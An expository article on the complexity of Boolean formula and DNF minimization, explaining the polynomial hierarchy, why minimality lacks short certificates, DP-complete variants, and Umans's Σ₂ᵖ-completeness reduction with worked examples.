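# Formula and Circuit Minimization and the Second Level of the Polynomial Hierarchy

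## What is being minimized, and what is the polynomial hierarchy?

Formula minimization is the problem of finding the smallest formula that computes the same function as a given Boolean formula. It comes up in logic synthesis, the stage of chip design that turns a specification into gates. *The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer 2008) notes that engineers routinely run heuristics on fairly large instances there. The problem also comes up in explaining classifiers. If a formula describes everything a classifier does, a smallest equivalent formula is a natural candidate for the most readable explanation that is still completely faithful. This application led Jaakkola (2026) to the problem in *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*.

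Many familiar puzzles, such as coloring a map with three colors, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. A claim that a formula is as small as possible seems hard even to check. Complexity theorists use the polynomial hierarchy to classify this extra difficulty, and formula minimization led them to define it.

### Formulas, circuits and size

A Boolean variable has one of two values, true (1) or false (0). An assignment fixes a value for every variable at once, so n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. Formulas join variables with AND (∧), OR (∨) and NOT (¬). A literal is a variable or its negation, x or ¬x, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each term being an AND of literals. Here is a DNF on three variables:

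φ = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y ∧ z)

Its truth table gives the output for each of the eight assignments. The last column does the same for another formula, x ∧ (y ∨ z).

| x | y | z | φ | x ∧ (y ∨ z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two output columns agree in every row, so the formulas are equivalent: they give the same output on every assignment.

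The size of a formula is the number of occurrences of literals in it, so ANDs, ORs and NOTs are not counted. Schaefer and Umans (2008) use this measure in the compendium of hard problems in *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, and by it φ has size 5. Jaakkola counts occurrences of variables instead, which gives the same number. Because NOTs don't add to the size, Jaakkola also assumes that every NOT is directly in front of a variable. De Morgan's rules can move the NOTs there without adding a literal, by turning ¬(a ∧ b) into ¬a ∨ ¬b, and ¬(a ∨ b) into ¬a ∧ ¬b.

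The literal ¬y in φ is superfluous, and dropping it leaves (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z), which has size 4. No equivalent DNF is smaller. The output depends on all three variables, so every equivalent formula must contain each of them and have size at least 3. A DNF of size 3 would therefore contain exactly one literal for each variable, but such a DNF is true on one, five or seven of the eight assignments, whereas φ is true on three. The formula x ∧ (y ∨ z), which is not a DNF, is equivalent to φ and has the minimum size of 3.

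The minimum size depends on which shapes of formula are allowed. Min DNF is the problem of deciding, given a DNF and a number k, whether some equivalent DNF has size at most k. Minimum Equivalent Expression (MEE) is the same problem for formulas of any shape. Posing these as yes-or-no questions loses little, because anyone who can answer them for every k can find the minimum size by trying successive values.

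A circuit is a network of logic gates in which one gate's output can feed several others. A formula is a circuit without such reuse. One example of the difference is the function that is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true. The obvious formula for it must include "exactly one of x and y" twice, once as it stands and once negated, while a circuit can compute that part once and wire the result to both places. The usual measure of circuit size is the number of gates.

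In the example, checking eight rows was enough. With 100 variables the truth table has about 10³⁰ rows, although the formula may fit on one line. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, here the formula, and call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length. Such an algorithm runs in polynomial time, but writing out the truth table does not. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm.

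### Four classes, by their quantifiers

A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that lets a polynomial-time checker confirm the answer. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment makes a formula true. The certificate is such an assignment, and the checker evaluates the formula on it. A problem is in coNP if every no-answer has a certificate. Deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is in coNP, since a single assignment on which they differ proves that they are not.

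MEE fits neither pattern in any obvious way. A small formula ψ looks like a certificate for "yes", but the checker still has to confirm that ψ agrees with φ on every assignment, and that is the equivalence question again. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook draft, deal with such problems by allowing two quantifiers in a row. A problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") if there is a polynomial-time check M such that, for every input w,

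the answer is yes ⇔ there is a u such that for all v, M(w, u, v) succeeds,

with u and v of polynomial length. Swapping the quantifiers gives Π₂ᵖ ("pi two p"), which consists of the complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems, that is, the same problems with yes and no exchanged.

| Class | The answer is yes when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | there is a u that passes the check | SAT: some assignment makes φ true |
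| coNP | every v passes the check | Equivalence: φ and ψ agree on every assignment |
| Σ₂ᵖ | there is a u such that every v passes | MEE: some ψ of size at most k agrees with φ on every assignment |
| Π₂ᵖ | for every u there is a v that passes | Minimality: every formula smaller than φ differs from it on some assignment |

NP and coNP each lie inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, because a checker can ignore one of its two strings. Three alternating quantifiers give the third level, four give the fourth, and so on. The polynomial hierarchy is the union of all these levels. It lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

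### Oracles

An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any instance of a given problem in one step. Giving the checker of an NP problem access to an oracle for SAT produces the class "NP with an NP oracle", written NPᴺᴾ, which equals Σ₂ᵖ. Both directions of Arora and Barak's proof are worth going through because they recur in arguments about minimization.

For a Σ₂ᵖ problem, the certificate is u, and the checker must confirm that every v passes. Whether some v fails is an NP question, so the checker queries the oracle on that and accepts u if the answer is "no". For MEE, u is the small formula ψ, and one oracle call determines whether ψ and φ differ on any assignment.

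The other direction requires eliminating the oracle. Suppose a checker confirms its certificate by making many calls to a SAT oracle, where later calls may depend on earlier answers. Then u can contain the certificate, a claimed answer for each call, and a satisfying assignment for each claimed "yes". A claimed "no" has no obvious short evidence, but it means that every assignment fails, so v can range over candidate assignments for all the "no" calls together while the check verifies that none works. One "there is" followed by one "for all" therefore replaces all the oracle calls, however many there are.

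### Reductions and completeness

Theorists show that a problem is among the hardest in its class by translating the other problems of the class into it. A many-one reduction is a polynomial-time translation of each instance of one problem into a single instance of another with the same answer. A Turing reduction is more general. It is a polynomial-time algorithm for the first problem that may call an oracle for the second many times, choose later questions based on earlier answers, and process the answers in any way. Stephen Cook used Turing reductions in his 1971 paper on NP-completeness (Fortnow 2005, *Beyond NP*). A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it, and theorists should specify which kind of reduction they mean.

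The distinction between Turing and many-one reductions has consequences. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so one call to a SAT oracle, with the answer flipped, decides whether a formula is a tautology. This is a Turing reduction from tautology, which is coNP-complete, to SAT, which is NP-complete. A many-one reduction cannot flip the answer, and if one existed from tautology to SAT, NP would equal coNP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP (Arora and Barak set a version of this as an exercise).

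For MEE the gap is similar but narrower. Suppose someone found short certificates for its yes-answers, which would put MEE in NP. If MEE is complete for Σ₂ᵖ under many-one reductions, every problem in Σ₂ᵖ would also have short certificates, because each instance could be translated into an MEE instance whose certificate would serve for the original. Completeness under Turing reductions alone would imply only that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

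Each level of the hierarchy has a complete problem built directly from its definition. For Σ₂ᵖ it is the set of true statements "there is a u such that for all v, φ(u, v)", where φ is a Boolean formula and u and v are blocks of variables. Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer, who found these problems, offered them as a starting point for finding natural complete problems and did not claim that they were natural themselves. Fortnow confirms that the later completeness proofs for the second and third levels all start from them, directly or through intermediate problems.

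### What a collapse would mean

The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, further quantifiers add no power. Arora and Barak state that if Σᵢᵖ = Πᵢᵖ at some level i, every higher level equals that one, and that if P = NP, the whole hierarchy equals P. The second claim is easy to see for Σ₂ᵖ. If P = NP, then P = coNP, so a polynomial-time algorithm can do the inner "for all v" check. That leaves a single "there is a u" in front of a polynomial-time check, which is an NP problem and therefore in P.

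Hardness for Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice because design tools often call a subroutine that decides whether a formula is always true, which is coNP-hard. Buchfuhrer points out that if a minimization problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, even a polynomial-time algorithm with perfect subroutines of this kind cannot solve it unless the hierarchy collapses.

Nobody has proved that the polynomial hierarchy is infinite. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) describes this as a working hypothesis: theorists presume that any assumption that would make the hierarchy finite is false. They therefore believe, for instance, that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, because such circuits would collapse the hierarchy to its second level. For every k there is an oracle relative to which the hierarchy has exactly k levels, and there are other oracles relative to which it is infinite, so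 an argument that works unchanged in the presence of every oracle cannot settle whether the hierarchy is infinite.

The expectation that the hierarchy is infinite extends the widespread belief that P ≠ NP. William Gasarch's third poll of theorists and others, in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, found that 88% of 124 respondents believed P ≠ NP in 2019, up from 61% in 2002 and 83% in 2012. On the blog Computational Complexity (2019), Gasarch put the figure at 99% among those he judged to have thought about the problem a lot. The polls measure belief in a weaker claim, though, because an infinite hierarchy implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would be compatible with a collapse to a level above P.

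In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives an intuition for why P ≠ NP. If P = NP, some efficient algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, which seems impossible to him, though he adds that this is no proof. As of December 2026, whether P = NP is still an open question.

Beliefs of this kind can be wrong. Many hardness results rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability for ANDs of three-literal clauses) needs time 2ᶜⁿ on n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This is still far above any polynomial,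 so it neither refutes P ≠ NP nor collapses the hierarchy. But it is a reason to state the condition "unless the hierarchy collapses" with each result that depends on it.

### From Shannon to Garey and Johnson

In 1949, before any of these classes were defined, Claude Shannon wrote that designing circuits is very difficult and that it is "even more difficult to show" that a circuit so found is the most economical one. He attributed this to "the large number of essentially different networks available". Arora and Barak open their chapter on the hierarchy with the passage.

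In 1972 Meyer and Stockmeyer, a professor and his graduate student at MIT, published a paper whose title result concerned regular expressions. In it they also considered MINIMAL, the set of formulas that have no shorter equivalent. Neither MINIMAL nor its complement seemed to lie in NP. But an NP procedure with an oracle for equivalence can recognize the formulas that are not minimal, by guessing a shorter formula and asking the oracle whether the two are equivalent. This places MINIMAL in Π₂ᵖ. (Fortnow, who tells this story, places MINIMAL itself in NP with an NP oracle, but strictly the procedure places its complement there.) The same idea led to a hierarchy of classes, each with the one below as its oracle. In 2008 Schaefer and Umans still gave the complexity of MINIMAL as unknown.

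MEE, with its explicit bound k, became the standard version. Michael Garey and David Johnson used it to motivate the second level in their 1979 guide to NP-completeness, and listed its exact complexity as an open problem. Membership in Σ₂ᵖ was plain from the definition. Hardness was the difficulty. Buchfuhrer gives the year in which it fell for Min DNF, and Jaakkola the years for MEE:

- **1998:** Christopher Umans proves that Min DNF is complete for Σ₂ᵖ under many-one reductions.
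- **2008:** David Buchfuhrer and Umans prove that MEE is complete for Σ₂ᵖ under Turing reductions, and so is its restriction to formulas of any fixed depth from three up.
- **2026:** Reijo Jaakkola publishes a proof, found by the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1, that MEE is complete for Σ₂ᵖ under many-one reductions.

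## Why is a smaller formula not yet a disproof of minimality?

A smaller formula ψ disproves the minimality of a formula φ only if the two compute the same function, which means they must agree on every assignment. Someone given only ψ still needs a reason to believe that they do.

### Three claims and their flaws

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The table repeats the quantifiers of each and adds what would count as a flaw in it and what someone needs to confirm that flaw.

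| Claim | Form and class | The claim is false if | What confirms the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: φ and ψ compute the same function | for all v (coNP) | φ and ψ differ on some assignment | that assignment |
| Small equivalent: φ has an equivalent of size at most k | there is a ψ such that for all v (Σ₂ᵖ) | every formula of size at most k differs from φ somewhere | an argument that rules out all these formulas |
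| Minimality: no smaller formula is equivalent to φ | for all smaller ψ there is a v (Π₂ᵖ) | some smaller formula agrees with φ everywhere | that formula, plus a proof of equivalence |

One assignment on which two formulas differ is enough to refute a claim that they are equivalent, no matter how the assignment was found. Finding it may be very hard. For example, the AND of 100 variables and the constant "false" differ on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so a billion random tests would find it with probability below one in 10²¹.

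A smaller formula ψ disproves minimality only if it is equivalent to the original formula. One assignment on which the two formulas differ is enough to refute equivalence, but no single assignment can prove it, and equivalent formulas are not known to always have short proofs of equivalence.

If the claim that φ has a small equivalent formula is false, no single counterexample refutes it, because every small formula differs from φ on some assignment. Over 100 variables there are 200 literals, so a formula with 20 literal occurrences can contain any of about 10⁴⁶ sequences of literals, even before counting the ways to place the ANDs and ORs. A list with one such assignment for each formula would be far too long to be a certificate.

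If k is one less than the size of φ, then φ has an equivalent formula of size at most k exactly when φ is not minimal. Disproving minimality is therefore a special case of proving that a small equivalent exists.

### An example with three variables

Write xy for x ∧ y, and take

φ = xy ∨ ¬xz ∨ yz  (size 6)

ψ = xy ∨ ¬xz  (size 4)

ψ computes "if x then y, otherwise z". The only difference between the two formulas is the term yz.

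| x | y | z | xy | ¬xz | yz | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The term yz is true in two rows, and in each of them another term is also true. The last two columns agree in all eight rows, so φ is not minimal. Here the disproof consists of ψ and the table, which shows that ψ is equivalent to φ.

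Is ψ itself minimal? Assume, as before, that every NOT is directly in front of a variable. If x occurred only without a NOT, switching x from 0 to 1 could never turn the output from 1 to 0. With y = 0 and z = 1 it does exactly that, so ¬x must occur. With y = 1 and z = 0 the same switch turns the output from 0 to 1, so x must also occur without a NOT. The output depends on y and on z too, which adds at least one occurrence of each. That makes four, for formulas of any shape. (Jaakkola uses the same kind of bound, that certain variables must occur with both signs, in the 2026 proof.)

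With 100 variables, checking the whole table at a billion rows a second would take some 40 trillion years.

Many equivalences on 100 variables have short proofs that don't require checking every row of the truth table. If we replace y and z in the example by two large formulas A and B that share the other 99 variables, xA ∨ ¬xB ∨ AB is still equivalent to xA ∨ ¬xB, because where A and B are both true, either x is true and so is xA, or x is false and ¬xB is true. The obstacle is that no known method provides a short, quickly checkable proof for every true equivalence. Such a method would put equivalence in NP, and because equivalence is coNP-complete, even for DNFs, NP would then equal coNP.

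The extreme case is an unsatisfiable formula, one that no assignment makes true. Its smallest equivalent is the constant "false", to which Jaakkola assigns size 0. No search for a smaller formula is needed, because the candidate is always "false" and nothing can be smaller. If a formula with 10,000 literals is unsatisfiable, "false" is the optimal answer, but writing it down does not help a skeptic see that it is correct. All the difficulty lies in showing that no assignment makes the formula true.

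Deciding whether a DNF is equivalent to the constant "true", that is, true on every assignment, is coNP-complete. Checking whether it is equivalent to "false" is easy, because a DNF is unsatisfiable exactly when every term contains some variable and its negation.

### What would follow if certificates always existed

The following theorem covers certificates of every kind, including any cleverer ones that do not consist of a smaller formula and a proof.

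**Theorem.** If every true statement of the form "φ has an equivalent formula of size at most k" had a polynomial-size certificate that could be checked in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP.

To prove it, suppose such certificates exist, and let φ be any formula. Choose a variable y that does not occur in φ, and consider the statement "φ ∧ y has an equivalent of size at most 0".

- If φ is unsatisfiable, so is φ ∧ y. It is equivalent to "false", which has size 0, so the statement is true and has a certificate.
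- If φ is satisfiable, fix an assignment that makes it true. On that assignment the output of φ ∧ y changes whenever y does, so every equivalent formula must contain y and has size at least 1. The statement is false, and no certificate for it can pass the check.

A certificate for the statement is thus a certificate that φ is unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would have certificates for its yes-answers, and coNP would be contained in NP. Taking complements shows that NP would also be contained in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

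The size assigned to constants doesn't affect the result. *On Constructing Minimal Formulae* (Dunne, 2009), for example, doesn't allow constants as formulas, so the shortest unsatisfiable formula is x ∧ ¬x, of size 2. The proof still works with φ ∧ y₁ ∧ y₂ ∧ y₃ instead of φ ∧ y, and with k = 2.

The theorem is proved here for MEE, where the formulas can have any shape and the bound k is part of the input. It also holds for Min DNF, because a DNF φ is true on every assignment exactly when φ ∨ y, where y is a new variable, has an equivalent DNF of size at most 0.

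Conversely, if NP = coNP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP, so MEE, which lies in Σ₂ᵖ, has certificates for small equivalents. Such certificates therefore exist in general if and only if NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

The proof needs only coNP-hardness, not Σ₂ᵖ-completeness. Schaefer and Umans call coNP-hardness trivial for MEE, and according to *Completeness in the Boolean Hierarchy* (Riege and Rothe, 2006), Meyer and Stockmeyer had already noted it for DNFs in the 1970s. The next section covers a stronger result, the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of Min DNF.

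Certificates for the false statements would be just as surprising. In 1997 Edith Hemaspaandra and Gerd Wechsung proved that MEE is hard for "parallel access to NP", the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it writes down a batch of NP questions and then receives all the answers at once. This class contains NP, so SAT has a many-one reduction to MEE. If every false statement "φ has an equivalent of size at most k" had a certificate, then through this reduction every unsatisfiable formula would have one too, and again NP would equal coNP.

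Dunne's main result separates the difficulty of finding ψ from the difficulty of checking it in a special case, where the task is to decide whether φ is equivalent to a single AND of literals or to a single OR of literals. Guessing the literals and checking them gives the usual Σ₂ᵖ bound, but Dunne shows that parallel access to NP is enough. The proof uses directed graphs, but there is also a direct way to see why no guessing is needed. If φ is satisfiable, the only AND that can work is the one containing every literal that is true whenever φ is true, and one NP question per literal identifies them. This leaves only one candidate and so removes the "there is", but the "for all" remains because checking even a single literal can require deciding unsatisfiability. When y does not occur in φ, the formula φ ∨ y is equivalent to y exactly if φ is unsatisfiable.

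### Is this very formula minimal?

The theorem does not carry over to MINIMAL, Meyer and Stockmeyer's original problem, which has no bound k. (The names are a trap here. Arora and Barak write MIN-DNF for the minimality question about DNFs, while Schaefer and Umans use Min DNF for the version with a bound.)

The proof would need a translation that turns unsatisfiable formulas into non-minimal ones and satisfiable formulas into minimal ones. Adding "∧ y" guarantees only the first part. If φ is unsatisfiable and contains any variable, φ ∧ y is not minimal. But φ = ab ∨ a¬b is satisfiable and equivalent to a, so φ ∧ y isn't minimal either, because a ∧ y is smaller and equivalent. A repaired translation would have to produce a minimal formula whenever φ is satisfiable, without being given the size of the smallest formula equivalent to φ.

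There is also a more substantive reason to think the two problems might differ, which is that a disproof of minimality can use whichever saving is easiest to prove. For example, if U is a huge unsatisfiable formula, showing that a ∧ a ∧ U has an equivalent of size 0 requires showing that it is unsatisfiable, but crossing out one a is enough to show that it isn't minimal.

MINIMAL is in Π₂ᵖ, but for a quarter of a century no lower bound was known. Hemaspaandra and Wechsung (1997) then proved in *The minimization problem for Boolean formulas* that it is coNP-hard. So if every minimal formula had a short, checkable proof of its minimality, NP would equal coNP. But even if NP and coNP differ, the result leaves open the possibility that every non-minimal formula has a short, checkable disproof of minimality.

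A proof that MINIMAL is Π₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions would rule out that possibility, again unless NP = coNP. In 2008 Buchfuhrer listed the question as open for every kind of formula and circuit in the thesis, even for DNFs, for which the problem is conjectured to be complete. Arora and Barak state the same conjecture. Jaakkola's 2026 theorem is about the version with a bound, and its reduction always sets the bound at least two below the size of the given formula, so solving the resulting instances is not the same as deciding whether that formula is minimal. As of December 2026, no completeness proof for MINIMAL seems to have appeared.

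A smaller formula ψ disproves the minimality of φ only if the two are equivalent, and deciding whether they are is coNP-complete. The problem is hard even when φ has the form χ ∧ y and ψ is the constant "false", because the two are then equivalent exactly when χ is unsatisfiable. Unless NP = coNP, some correct counterexamples to minimality therefore have no short confirmation. It remains open whether every non-minimal formula has some smaller equivalent, perhaps not the smallest, that is easy to confirm.

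### Local minimality

A weaker property is much easier to certify. Call a DNF locally minimal if dropping any one literal, or any one term, changes the function. Global minimality implies this, but the converse fails, as the following DNF shows:

χ = x¬y ∨ ¬xy ∨ x¬z ∨ ¬xz  (size 8)

It is true on the six assignments where x, y and z are not all equal, that is, every assignment except 000 and 111.

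Dropping a literal from any of the terms leaves a single literal, which is true on either 000 or 111, where χ is false. So no literal is superfluous. Nor is any term, because each is the only one that is true on some assignment:

| Term | Assignment that only this term covers |
|---|---|
| x¬y | 101 |
| ¬xy | 010 |
| x¬z | 110 |
| ¬xz | 001 |

But x¬y ∨ y¬z ∨ ¬xz, of size 6, computes the same function. Size 6 is the minimum because each of the three variables must occur with both signs, by the argument used for ψ above. Deletions alone cannot turn χ into this formula; one has to remove two terms and add a new one, y¬z.

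Six assignments were enough to certify that χ is locally minimal. In general, a DNF with s literal occurrences and t terms has s + t single deletions, and if it is locally minimal, one assignment per deletion shows that the deletion changes the function. These assignments certify the claim, so the problem is in NP. A false claim is again awkward to refute, because one must prove that some deletion leaves an equivalent formula, as deleting the term yz did in the first example.

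Deleting terms one at a time until no more can be removed also doesn't always delete as many as possible. The function computed by χ has six two-literal terms available: x¬y, ¬xy, y¬z, ¬yz, x¬z and ¬xz. Start from the OR of all six. Deleting y¬z and ¬yz first gives χ, which has four terms and can't be reduced further by deletion, while a different order of deletions ends with three. Schaefer and Umans list the problem of deciding whether some k or fewer terms of a given DNF compute the same function as complete for Σ₂ᵖ, so allowing only deletions doesn't help if the goal is to find the best set of them.

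### Prime implicants and the class DP

A term is an implicant of a formula D if D is true whenever the term is true. It is a prime implicant if removing any literal would stop it from being an implicant. Every term of a minimum DNF is a prime implicant, since otherwise a shorter term could replace it.

Deciding whether a term T is a prime implicant of D involves two questions. The first is whether T is an implicant, which is a statement about all assignments and so is in coNP. The second is whether T stops being an implicant when any one of its literals is removed, which is in NP because one assignment per literal is enough to prove it. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class DP for problems that combine NP and coNP conditions in this way. A problem is in DP if its yes-instances are exactly those shared by some NP problem and some coNP problem. DP is different from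 NP ∩ coNP, where each problem must have certificates for both yes and no answers. Two questions to a SAT oracle decide any problem in DP, so the class lies within both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ.

Buchfuhrer reports that two groups independently proved the recognition of prime implicants DP-complete, and gives the translation that one of them used. It starts from a typical DP question: given two formulas α and β, each an AND of clauses, is α satisfiable and β unsatisfiable? Rename variables so that α and β share none, add a new variable y, and ask whether the one-literal term y is a prime implicant of

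D = ¬α ∨ (¬β ∧ y).

By De Morgan's rules, ¬α and ¬β are DNFs, and multiplying y into the terms of ¬β makes D a DNF too. When y is true, D becomes ¬α ∨ ¬β, so y is an implicant exactly if α and β can't both be true, that is, if at least one of them is unsatisfiable. Dropping y, the only literal, leaves the empty term, which is an implicant only if D is always true. When y is false, D becomes ¬α, so D is always true exactly if α is unsatisfiable. So y is a prime implicant exactly if α is satisfiable and β is not.

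In this construction, y may not be an implicant of D. A term already in D is always an implicant, so only the NP question remains. This is why local minimality of a DNF is in NP, not just in the larger class.

The coNP half appears again when the function is fixed in advance. Riege and Rothe describe the problem of deciding whether an AND of three-literal clauses is unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable whichever clause is removed. Papadimitriou and David Wolfe proved this problem DP-complete. The smallest example on three variables contains all eight clauses that x, y and z can form when each is either negated or not. Each clause excludes exactly one assignment, so together they exclude all eight, and removing any clause leaves one assignment that satisfies the rest. No clause is superfluous, yet the formula has size 24 and its smallest equivalent is the constant "false", of size 0.

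## Why is minimizing a DNF complete for the second level?

The theorem on certificates used only the coNP-hardness of checking equivalence. Umans proved in 1998 that Min DNF is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, so even a perfect equivalence checker would not make it possible to find the smallest DNF quickly unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The journal version, *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants*, followed in 2001. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) credits Umans with solving a long-standing open problem of Stockmeyer.

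Membership in Σ₂ᵖ is the easy half, as it is for MEE. The hard half is a chain of two many-one reductions. It starts from statements of the form "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)" and ends at Min DNF, and the problem in the middle is Shortest Implicant Core:

*Given a DNF D, an implicant C of D and a number k, do some k or fewer literals of C already form an implicant of D?*

For example, {a, b} is an implicant of ab ∨ a¬b, and so is {a}, so for k = 1 the answer is yes. The problem has the Σ₂ᵖ pattern because the question is whether there is a subset of C such that D is true on all assignments that make the subset true.

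### Two literals for every choice

Deciding whether "there is an x such that for all y, φ(x, y)" is true, where x = x₁, …, xₙ and y are blocks of variables, remains complete for Σ₂ᵖ when φ is a 3-DNF, a DNF with at most three literals per term. (An AND of clauses would not do. After discarding clauses that are always true, one could cross out the y-literals and see whether x satisfies what is left, so the "for all y" would cost nothing.)

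Umans's proof starts from these statements. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), it conjoins a 3-DNF with a second, specially built one. A short argument of the same kind follows.

Choosing x means choosing, for every i, whether xᵢ is true or false. To turn this into a choice of literals, take two new variables for every xᵢ: pᵢ, which stands for "xᵢ is true", and qᵢ, which stands for "xᵢ is false". Replace every xᵢ in φ by pᵢ and every ¬xᵢ by qᵢ, and call the result φ\*. For instance, x₁y ∨ ¬x₁x₂ becomes p₁y ∨ q₁p₂. Now consider

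ψ = φ\* ∧ (p₁ ∨ q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ qₙ).

**Claim.** ψ has an implicant of at most n literals exactly when some x makes φ(x, y) true for all y.

- Suppose such an x exists. Choose pᵢ if xᵢ is true and qᵢ if it is false. Whenever these n literals are true, so is every clause pᵢ ∨ qᵢ. For any y, some term of φ is true at (x, y), and its translation contains only chosen literals and true y-literals. So φ\* is true as well.
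- Suppose ψ has an implicant of at most n literals. It must contain pᵢ or qᵢ for every i, since otherwise one could set both to false and make ψ false. That already uses up all n literals, so the implicant contains exactly one literal from each pair and nothing else. Read off x from it. Now set the unchosen p's and q's to false and give y any values. ψ is true, so some term of φ\* is true, and it can contain only chosen literals and true y-literals. The corresponding term of φ is therefore true at (x, y).

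The pairs make the size budget constrain the implicant. With only one literal per variable, an implicant could omit some of the xᵢ, and we could infer little from its size about which x it encodes.

The trouble is that ψ isn't a DNF. Multiplying out the n clauses can produce 2ⁿ times as many terms, far too many for a polynomial-time translation. But an implicant has to keep the formula true for both values of every variable it leaves free, and this makes it possible to replace ANDs by ORs. For any formulas A and B and a new variable w,

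A ∧ B is true ⇔ (w ∧ A) ∨ (¬w ∧ B) is true for both values of w.

So w selects which of the two requirements applies, and since w is free, both must hold. With selector variables w₁, …, wₙ, one can combine all n + 1 requirements in ψ this way:

D = [¬w₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬wₙ ∧ (φ\* ∨ p₁q₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙqₙ)] ∨ w₁p₁ ∨ w₁q₁ ∨ … ∨ wₙpₙ ∨ wₙqₙ

Multiplying out the bracket only attaches the n negated selectors to each term inside it. If φ has t terms, D has t + 3n terms. The given implicant is C = {p₁, q₁, …, pₙ, qₙ}, and k = n.

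The new terms pᵢqᵢ ensure that C is an implicant of D, as the definition of the problem requires. For example, if φ is x₁y, then φ\* = p₁y is false when y = 0, even if every p and q is true. Adding the term p₁q₁ makes the formula true in this case.

The proofs of both directions are almost the same as before. If x makes φ(x, y) true for all y, take the corresponding n literals. When some wᵢ is true, wᵢpᵢ or wᵢqᵢ is true, and when all selectors are false, φ\* is true, so D is true in every case. Conversely, take an implicant of at most n literals from C. If it contained neither pᵢ nor qᵢ, setting both to false, wᵢ to true and the other selectors to false would make D false. So it contains exactly one literal from each pair. Set the selectors and all unchosen p's and q's to false. Then no pᵢqᵢ is true, so φ\* must be true for every y, and therefore φ(x, y) is too.

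For a tiny instance, take φ = x ∨ ¬xy, with a single x and a single y. Setting x = 1 makes φ true for both values of y, while x = 0 fails at y = 0. The reduction gives

D = ¬wp ∨ ¬wqy ∨ ¬wpq ∨ wp ∨ wq,  C = {p, q},  k = 1.

The literal p alone is an implicant, because whenever p is true, either ¬wp or wp is true. The literal q alone is not an implicant, because D is false at q = 1, p = w = y = 0, which corresponds to the earlier failure of x = 0.

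Other hardness proofs now reduce from Shortest Implicant Core. *Directed Ear Anonymity* (2024) does so for a problem about directed graphs, and *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) does so for finding a smallest set of features that fixes a classifier's decision.

### The same problem as a covering problem

A set of literals {c₁, …, cₖ} is an implicant of D exactly when, on every assignment, D is true or some cᵢ is false:

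c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₖ implies D ⇔ D ∨ ¬c₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬cₖ is always true.

The right-hand side is a covering condition if we treat each formula as the set of assignments that make it true. Each ¬cᵢ covers half of all assignments, and the question is whether D and at most k of these halves together cover every assignment. Buchfuhrer defines Succinct Set Cover in this form and credits its completeness for Σ₂ᵖ to a 1999 paper by Umans. "Succinct" refers to the input, in which short formulas describe sets that can have exponentially many elements. Ordinary set cover, where the input lists the elements of every set, is only NP-complete.

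In the tiny instance, D ∨ ¬p is always true, so D and one half suffice. D ∨ ¬q is false when q = 1 and p = w = y = 0.

Shortest Implicant Core differs from Succinct Set Cover only in promising that all of C works. An arbitrary instance of Succinct Set Cover might have no cover, but Buchfuhrer notes that taking all the negated variables always gives one in the instances the hardness proof produces.

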